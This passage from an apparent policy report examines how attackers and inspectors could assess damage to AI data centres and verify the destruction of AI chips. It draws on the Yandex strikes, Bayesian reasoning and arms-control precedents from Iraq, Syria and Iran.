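Cloudflare's measurements also led people to overestimate how much the strikes had affected Russia's wider online operations. After the Vladimir strike, automated requests from one Yandex network fell to 0.4 per cent of their two-week peak. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Yandex bot traffic nearly eliminated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* said the world was "getting a break from Russian bots". President Zelenskyy told a security forum in Warsaw that it had become a little easier to breathe on social media.

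Most of the network's traffic came from the programs that a search engine uses to read and index websites, which do not post about elections. 24 Chasa (2026) reports that Cloudflare found one such program, YandexBot, made 78.1 per cent of the requests in a sample from the network. A search company short of servers has good reason to stop indexing before it stops serving customers, so some of the drop may have been deliberate.

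Yandex's cloud network carried more suspicious traffic, including scans for security flaws, but much of it moved to other Russian hosting companies. Overall traffic from Russian internet addresses fell by only 0.6 per cent, and bot activity on one social platform by 5.7 per cent, according to Channel 24. Cloudflare found no evidence that the strikes had interrupted social media manipulation, though it acknowledged that its own traffic gives an incomplete view. Cybernews' *Yandex bot traffic fell, but the troll farm story does not hold* adds that covert influence operations usually hide behind hacked devices, proxies and Western cloud providers.

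Channel 24 then drew another unsupported conclusion, that Russia had put restoring its bots ahead of restoring services for the public. The measurements show that bot operators changed hosts faster than Yandex repaired data centres. This would be expected even without a government decision, because moving a program can take a few hours.

### Why a dark site is weak evidence

Bayes' theorem shows how much an observation should change an estimate. Suppose that before looking, an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it destroyed the accelerators. The alternative is that only the supporting systems failed. The site would go dark 95 per cent of the time if the accelerators were gone and 80 per cent of the time if they were not. Once the attacker sees that the site is dark, the probability that the accelerators are gone is

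(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.54.

The outage has raised the estimated probability of destruction by only four percentage points, because the site was likely to go dark whether or not it was destroyed. If the site had stayed lit, the estimate would have fallen to 20 per cent. A lit site is therefore much stronger evidence of survival than a dark one is of destruction.

Raising the estimate from 50 to 90 per cent would take 13 independent signs of this strength. The attacker might soon collect 13 signs, such as missing heat, missing traffic and customer complaints, but they would not be independent. A single power loss could cause all of them, so adding them up would count the same event repeatedly.

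Other evidence can do more. The table starts from the 54 per cent above and adds one further observation in each row, again with invented numbers:

| Further observation | Chance of it if the accelerators are gone | Chance of it if they survived | New estimate that they are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still dark after six months; the owner cannot move machines | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Still dark after six months; the owner can move machines | 90% | 80% | 57% |
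| The owner says they survived | 40% | 90% | 35% |
| A reliable insider reports seeing them destroyed | 70% | 5% | 94% |

The second row is closest to the Yandex case. A long outage would normally suggest serious damage, but once a company has moved its machines, the old building can stay dark for years whatever their condition. The weight the owner's statement deserves depends on how often such an owner would lie. If it would claim survival 90 per cent of the time whether or not the machines had survived, the statement would not change the attacker's estimate of the damage.

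The calculation also leaves out partial losses. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the accelerators fits neither possibility and might barely slow the rival's next training run. An attacker trying to cause delay would need a probability for each possible loss, from none of the accelerators to all of them.

### Assessing covert sabotage

Covert sabotage might leave no burnt roof or outage to assess. Ordinary training runs stop and restart so often that a damaged run may look normal even to its operators. Suppose a cluster averages 10 interruptions a week and sabotage adds three. The weekly number normally varies by about three in either direction (the square root of 10), so 13 interruptions would not be unusual. If nothing else changed, the owner would need more than four weeks of records before the excess reached twice the normal variation. Even then, the owner's engineers would probably first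 suspect a bad batch of chips or a recent software update.

The attacker may not know whether its attack worked. It could watch from inside the rival's systems while its access lasted, but a defender that discovered the intrusion could cut off its access or feed it false results. A human source might not know either. An engineer who believed the cluster had a hardware fault would report one, and the attacker could not tell whether it had caused the fault.

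The attacker might wait for the rival's next model. A late or weak model might mean the sabotage had worked, but developers also misjudge schedules and try methods that fail. To measure the effect, the attacker would need to know how good the model would have been without the sabotage, and even the developer couldn't say that with confidence. The same uncertainty might lead a government that expects attacks on its AI projects to blame a rival for an expensive failure that its own engineers caused, and to retaliate.

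The damage from Stuxnet was easier for outsiders to assess. International inspectors regularly visited Iran's enrichment plant and reported how many centrifuges were installed and how many were enriching uranium. Analysts comparing the reports could see that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 machines around the end of 2009, or about one in nine of those installed, in line with Abecassis's figure of 11 per cent. They could not be certain that the worm was responsible for all the replacements, because this type of centrifuge broke down often. A sabotaged training run would have no inspectors' reports to compare, and counting the chips wouldn't help, because a corrupted run can leave all of them in place and working.

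### Who gains from a wrong estimate

The officers who planned an attack and the politicians who approved it want it to have worked. If they promised a long delay and an estimate finds that the rival lost little, it looks as if they risked a war for little gain. Opponents of the attack have an incentive to understate the damage. Early leaks are therefore unreliable and can err in either direction, as the dispute over Iran's nuclear sites has shown.

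Attacked governments tend to play down the damage at first. After the Sasovo strike, the regional governor said that air defences had shot down two drones and that the roof of an enterprise in the district was on fire, according to UA.News' *Satellite images have captured damage to Yandex's data center in Russia*. His description gave little indication that the fire was at one of the country's main data centres. Yandex's press office was more open, confirming that the site had shut down completely, although it called the event an "incident" that had affected part of the infrastructure.

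A victim might also exaggerate the damage to gain foreign sympathy, money from its government or, above all, an end to the attacks. This makes Yandex's statement that its supercomputers survived seem more believable, since a company afraid of another strike might prefer its enemy to think they were destroyed. But Yandex also had nervous investors and customers to reassure, and it kept the machines' new locations secret, which made it less risky to say they still existed. Its later admission of permanent data loss is some evidence of its honesty, although customers would have discovered the loss anyway.

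Some concealment has nothing to do with the damage. On the day of the first strike, journalists noticed that Yandex's map service blurred satellite images of the company's four cloud data centres. The Insider reports that nobody knows when or why Yandex did this. The blurring might have been an old precaution. It did little to stop outsiders from assessing the damage, because Airbus and Planet Labs sold their own images.

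### Attacking again without knowing

An attacker that can't tell whether the accelerators survived may decide to strike again to make sure. On the 54 per cent estimate above, more than half of such strikes would target accelerators that were already destroyed. Those strikes would still risk escalation and endanger repair crews and neighbours.

Let *s* be the chance that the accelerators survived, *B* the benefit of destroying them if they did, and *C* the cost of another attack, which the attacker pays in either case. A repeat attack is worthwhile only if

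*s* × *B* > *C*.

If the only evidence is that the site has gone dark, *s* is 46 per cent, so the attack seems worthwhile even if its downside is nearly half as large as its benefit. With the insider's report, *s* falls to about 6 per cent and the same attack looks reckless. If each strike had a 70 per cent chance of destroying surviving accelerators, the attacker would need two more to be over 95 per cent sure that they were gone. The insider's report would give it almost the same confidence without another strike.

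While an attacker waits for better evidence, the owner may move its machines. Yandex said it had done so within 18 days of the first strike. An attacker that returned to the same buildings after that would have hit empty halls and had to search for the machines again.

A mistaken damage assessment can also lead to attacks on other sites. At the forum where Zelenskyy spoke, the Lithuanian prime minister urged allies to ask Kyiv to keep striking Russian data centres to protect their own elections, according to Charter 97 (2026). His recommendation relied on an effect on bots that Cloudflare's measurements did not support.

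## How others could verify that a capability is gone

Cloudflare could check the claim about Russian bots because it had its own measurements and took no part in the attack. After an attack on a leading AI project, other governments would want similarly independent evidence. Allies would need it to decide whether they still faced a threat, and a coalition that had imposed sanctions would need it to decide when to lift them. The attacker's own assessment would not be enough, even if it was honest, because much of the evidence behind it would be secret.

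### What others could establish

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by how much access they need. "National technical means", such as satellites, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while inspections need its approval. Other methods rely on rules about the hardware itself. For destroyed AI hardware, this suggests three settings, which support different claims:

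| Claim | Remote observation only | Inspectors admitted after a ceasefire | Destruction by prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site has stopped working | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| These particular chips are beyond repair | Rarely | Yes, if inspectors can identify the remains | Yes |
| Few chips remain elsewhere | No | Within a wide margin | Within a narrower margin, if the records are good |
| No copy of the weights remains | No | No | No |
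| The owner is not rebuilding | Only for large sites | As long as access lasts | As long as access lasts |

Immediately after an attack, outsiders would probably have to rely on remote observation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) finds that a state can learn about a rival's activities in broad terms, including its investment in computing and power, without the rival's cooperation. This can also expose gaps in what the rival declares. But visible damage to one site doesn't show whether the owner has more chips in another city.

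Inspectors who enter after a ceasefire can count machines, read documents and question staff, but the attack may have destroyed much of the evidence they need. Suppose a bombed site held 100,000 accelerators and the inspectors can identify the remains of 60,000. The other 40,000 may have burned beyond recognition, or the owner may have moved them before the attack. If the purchase records burned too, the inspectors might not know that the site had held 100,000.

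When an owner agrees in advance to destroy its chips, inspectors can count them while they still work and the paperwork is intact. The evidence is much better than in the other two settings, but only because the owner has accepted a negotiated limit, which the attacker in those settings failed to get or never sought.

### Drawing up the list

Most proposals for AI inspections borrow from nuclear and chemical arms control. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines each tool used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, for lessons that could apply to AI governance. Verification usually begins with the owner declaring what it has and where.

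Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, members would have 120 days to locate their large chip clusters, list the contents and bring the chips together at declared sites. Inspectors would accompany the transfers and check the chips against the documents. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport. Bringing the chips together makes violations easier to recognise, because a large cluster found anywhere else would be a violation whatever it was computing.

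The draft's precedents include the Washington Naval Treaty, whose members listed their capital ships and tonnage, and the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that an enemy could use a declaration of AI sites to choose military targets, but argues that the same risk did not stop the superpowers and that deterrence and shielding could reduce it. This is less reassuring for a country that has just been bombed for building AI. Both superpowers could answer an attack on their missile bases with nuclear weapons, but a defeated state would be disclosing the locations of its surviving sites without a comparable deterrent.

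Inspectors can't simply accept the declaration, so they compile a baseline inventory from other people's records. The expected number of chips is

*H* = *M* + *I* − *E* − *R*,

where *M* is the number that the country has made, *I* its imports, *E* its exports and *R* the number that it has already scrapped. Chip factories know how much they produced, and sellers know what they shipped and to whom. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that companies document each transfer along the supply chain and that inspectors audit inventories at the factories. This works best for chips that don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues describe existing chips as a challenge, though they think inspectors could trace many of them retroactively.

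Many chips can be unaccounted for even if nobody has hidden them. If the owners of a million chips scrapped 5 per cent of them a year for two years without recording it, nearly 100,000 would be missing. Smuggled chips cause the opposite error, because the country holds them but the seller's records place them somewhere else.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

An uncertain baseline limits what inspectors can conclude from counting destroyed chips. If they estimate that a country had 1,000,000 chips, give or take 10 per cent, and verify the destruction of 920,000, up to 180,000 could remain, because the country could have started with as many as 1,100,000. It could also have started with exactly 920,000 and have none left, and the destroyed chips alone would not show inspectors which was true.

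Whether 180,000 chips matter depends on what their owner could do with them. The formula for training time, *T* = *C* / (*u* × *R*), gives a rough answer. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that. Training another model with Grok 4's compute, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would then take:

| Hidden H100s | Time to train another Grok 4 |
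|---|---|
| 180,000 | 80 days |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years |

Inspectors who verify the destruction of 92 per cent of the expected total but leave 180,000 chips in doubt have therefore not shown that the capability is gone. If only 1,000 were in doubt, they would have shown it for an AI model of this size, at least for now. The inventory should record each chip's model as well as the number of chips, since 180,000 older A100s would have only about a third of the computing power.

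Destroying more chips doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how many there were originally. If the country handed over 1,000,000, up to 100,000 could still be hidden, and to bring that below 10,000 the inspectors would have to know the original total to within 1 per cent. Public estimates for China are much less precise. Epoch AI's figures imply a total between about 1.5 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so if inspectors watched China destroy 1.5 million, another 1.3 million might remain, or 13 times what Grok 4 needed. An intelligence agency may know more than Epoch AI, but to persuade anyone else it would have to reveal how it knew.

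Inspectors who find a gap have several options before they accuse anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask for an explanation, then investigate particular sites or people, and then demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could require the owner to switch off its remaining clusters during the investigation. The IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by recounting a facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. A recount would help if the 180,000-chip gap were a clerical error, but it can't find chips at an undeclared site.

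### Checking and destroying the chips

Inspectors can use serial numbers to track individual chips, so the owner can't present the same one twice. Printed labels are easy to copy, so Baker and colleagues want identifiers that are hard to fake. Some recent accelerators have a secret key, installed at the factory, that never leaves the chip. An inspector can send the chip a random number, which it signs with its key in a way no other chip could. The chip must be running for this to work, so the inspector has to do it before the chip is destroyed and can't use it on chips that have been through a fire.

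Chemical-weapons inspectors have the most experience of watching countries destroy what they own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires destruction to be "essentially irreversible". Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sampled the containers to confirm their contents, measured how much went into the destruction plant, and stayed on site while it was running. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. The work took 26 years, mainly because nerve agents and mustard gas are dangerous to handle. Chips don't pose that danger, and a plant that shredded 5,000 a day would get through a million in under seven months.

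"Irreversible" would need a definition for chips too. An owner can plug a disconnected accelerator back in, and may be able to move the processor from a broken circuit board to a new one. The inspectors would have to see the processor itself in pieces.

They would not have to test every item beforehand. If 2 per cent of the items that the owner presents are dummies, such as empty casings or faulty chips with new labels, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one is

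1 − 0.98^*n*.

For *n* = 150 this is about 95 per cent. The size of the shipment hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But 2 per cent of 920,000 is 18,400 chips, not far short of the 25,000 A100s that probably trained GPT-4, so inspectors might want to catch smaller frauds:

| Share of dummies | Genuine chips kept back, out of 920,000 | Chance that a sample of 150 finds one | Sample needed for 95% |
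|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,400 | 95% | about 150 |
| 1% | 9,200 | 78% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 920 | 14% | about 3,000 |

Even 3,000 tests would be little work compared with shredding nearly a million chips. But the results depend on how inspectors draw the sample. If the owner packs its dummies into one crate in 50, and the inspectors save time by opening ten crates and testing 15 items in each, they still test 150 items but have only an 18 per cent chance of opening a crate with dummies in it. The sample size also depends on how reliably the test detects dummies. If it misses half of them, the inspectors need twice as large a sample.

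Sampling protects against fraud only among the items the owner presents. Even a perfect result would leave 180,000 chips that may never have reached the inspectors.

Syria is the clearest warning that inspectors can do their work correctly and still miss weapons, because its declaration was incomplete. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW verified their destruction. In April 2017 Syrian forces killed dozens of people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the programme.

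Under the convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but Baker and colleagues note that nobody has ever carried one out. A government that requests one is publicly accusing another state, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Members of an AI agreement with the same right might be just as reluctant to use it.

### Watching for a new start

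Destroying chips achieves little if the country can secretly buy replacements. Monitoring therefore has to cover the supply of new chips, any chips the agreement lets the country keep, and places where it might be hiding others.

New chips are the easiest part, because few factories can make advanced ones. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check the locations and owners of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds shared export controls, under which a seller would in effect need an international licence to ship to a listed country. It concedes that this arrangement would be hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

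If a country keeps some chips for hospitals or weather forecasts, inspectors have to confirm that those chips aren't training a prohibited model. They could log the traffic between the machines or measure their power use, then compare the results with what the owner says the machines are doing. Neither method works on a large scale yet. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but five years of serious effort could make it possible. Devices outside the chips might take only months to design and install, while new security features inside the chips would take several years to reach most machines. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says that new tools could let states and companies prove compliance without exposing their secrets, which would remove a major reason to refuse verification.

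A total ban on large clusters would be simpler to check because, as Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors who only enforce a limit on ownership can ignore what the chips are used for. They still have to show that no undeclared cluster exists, which is the harder task. Satellite images can help, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement because an owner could put its machines underwater or disguise the building.

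People are a better source of information about hidden sites. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254, according to Baker and colleagues' count. If each of 287 people had an independent one-in-200 chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it is 76 per cent. With only 20 people, it would be 10 per cent. The real figures would be lower if the government chose loyal staff and watched them closely. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs, which would make whistleblowers less useful as secret projects became more dangerous.

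### Weights, data and know-how

The simplest way for an inspector to be confident that a particular storage drive no longer holds a model is to shred the drive. If the owner wants to keep it, the inspector can fill it to capacity with random data and then check that it returns every bit. If it does, the drive has no room left for anything else, provided that the inspector is right about its capacity.

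An inspector can't prove that no other copy of a model's weights exists, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Network logs might record a large file leaving the building, but someone could have carried a copy out by hand without it appearing in the logs. Inspection would be pointless for a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

The same goes for training data, and know-how can't be destroyed. Inspectors can interview engineers and track where they work, but they can't make them forget how to train a model. Chemists likewise still know how to make sarin under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to destroy their stocks and production plants. Inspectors then monitor the industrial chemicals that a new programme would need.

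AI agreements could focus on hardware for the same reason. Baker and colleagues compare AI resources by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Advanced chips are specialised, and thousands of them working together take up a lot of space, so inspectors can account for them with less intrusion into other activities.

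Controlling chips limits what a hidden copy can do. Loading K3's weights alone takes about 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government that had hidden the weights and 20 chips could run one copy for a few users, but it could not run the 100,000 artificial researchers in Hendrycks's example or train a successor. These limits address most of what concerns a state that fears an intelligence explosion, but they offer much less reassurance to anyone worried about a terrorist who needs only one copy for an afternoon.

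The protection also weakens as training methods improve. If better methods tripled each chip's effectiveness every year, the 1,000 hidden H100s that would need 40 years to match Grok 4 today would need only about 18 months after three years of progress. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on a fixed amount of compute can hold indefinitely, and think verification should aim to gain time for building defences. Ordinary hardware could also replace some of the missing computing power. By their comparison, 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, and millions of people own such cards.

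Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who defended the INF missile treaty in 1988 by telling senators that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". He thought the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough. An AI agreement might one day meet that standard for hardware, but for weights governments would have to settle for knowing that little hardware was left to run any surviving copy.

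### Iraq after 1991

The inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War came as close as any to ideal conditions for verification after a ceasefire. Iraq had lost, and UN Security Council Resolution 687 required it to declare its nuclear, chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes and accept their destruction under international supervision. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, had the right to go anywhere.

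When the air war against Iraq began, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than 20, including 16 main facilities, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Planners added some targets during the war, but they could not bomb sites they didn't know about. An assessment based only on the original list could have reported complete success after the attackers had destroyed about a tenth of the sites.

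Iraq's first declarations were false. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries removing calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme the following month. In September inspectors found documents on weapon design, and Iraq held them in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to hand the documents over. The bombing had hardly damaged Al Atheer, the centre for weapon design, and in 1992 the IAEA supervised the demolition of its main buildings.

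Good supplier records helped UNSCOM account for Iraq's Scud missiles. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 of them. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed dozens with no inspectors present, so UNSCOM later had to dig up the fragments and compare their serial numbers with Soviet records. It accounted for 817 of the 819, or 99.8 per cent. A baseline accurate to within 1 per cent might be realistic for AI chips if their sales records were as complete, but Iraq's case was simpler because it had one main supplier of Scuds and no black market in them.

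Other programmes took longer. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, four years after inspections began. Visits to the declared sites had not revealed the programme. Inspectors had become suspicious partly because invoices showed that foreign companies had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of growth medium, the food for bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could use.

Iraq also shows that a country can disarm and fail to prove it. The Duelfer Report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, again without witnesses and with few records. UNSCOM could not confirm this, and suspicion about the missing weapons became one of the main arguments for the 2003 invasion. A government that secretly wiped its models and crushed its chips to avoid a second attack might also be unable to prove it had done so, and remain under suspicion.

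These inspectors worked in a defeated country under sanctions, with powers that nobody is likely to get over the United States or China, and they still needed years. A war over AI between nuclear powers would more likely end in a truce, with each side deciding what the other could see.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. President Trump said the American strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment sites. A preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at only a few months. The CIA said key facilities would take years to rebuild, and in early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within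 months.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a country can lose its enrichment halls and keep its enriched uranium. Before the attack, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent that a bomb requires. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of this material would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for ten. If the bombing had destroyed or permanently buried nine-tenths of it, the remaining 44 kilograms would still be enough for one, and pictures of the craters could not rule out that Iran still had that much.

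The attack also ended the inspections that had produced the figure. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for safety reasons, according to the text of the IAEA's November 2026 report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return, and by 19 November the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the unaffected facilities. The next day its board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

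By then the agency had lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Inspectors who visit regularly and have seals and cameras in place don't have to remeasure everything each time, because they know nobody has touched it. Once that continuity is broken, the old figure is only a starting point. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Grossi told reporters in September 2026 that the agency needed to know whether the attacks had changed the stockpile and whether some places had become impossible to reach. Iran had not filed the special report that its agreement with the agency requires after such events.

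Inspectors never had a baseline for one site, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports, citing Reuters, that diplomats suspect the plant is inside a tunnel complex that the attackers struck, but nobody has confirmed its location or condition. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels but not whether the plant contains uranium.

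The war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, says that inspectors cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of the nuclear material it declared, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The report describes access as critical and asks Iran to take gradual steps towards it. The only exception to the lack of access is the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited in September.

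Tabnak correctly points out that this does not prove diversion. The agency can't tell either way, and governments will rely on their own assumptions. Some reports make this gap in verification look older than it is. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* describes the 440 kilograms as unverified for more than five years, but the agency calculated that figure just before the June 2025 attacks. The older dispute dates from 2019 and concerns possible undeclared material at other locations.

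Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Remote observation supports this claim, which is good evidence about large buildings because they are hard to restore unseen. It is much weaker evidence about the uranium, which fits in containers small enough for a car, or about a small enrichment plant elsewhere.

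Iran has little reason to clear up the doubt. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's demands, so Iran is now using access to bargain. An enemy would also learn from a full account what was left to bomb. Grossi rejects the argument that sending inspectors is too dangerous, because his teams already work near the front line in Ukraine, but he can't force Iran to admit inspectors.

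If they do return, they will have the same problem as inspectors counting chips. If they recovered and measured 350 kilograms, they would have to decide whether the other 90, enough for two bombs, were under the rubble or hidden elsewhere.
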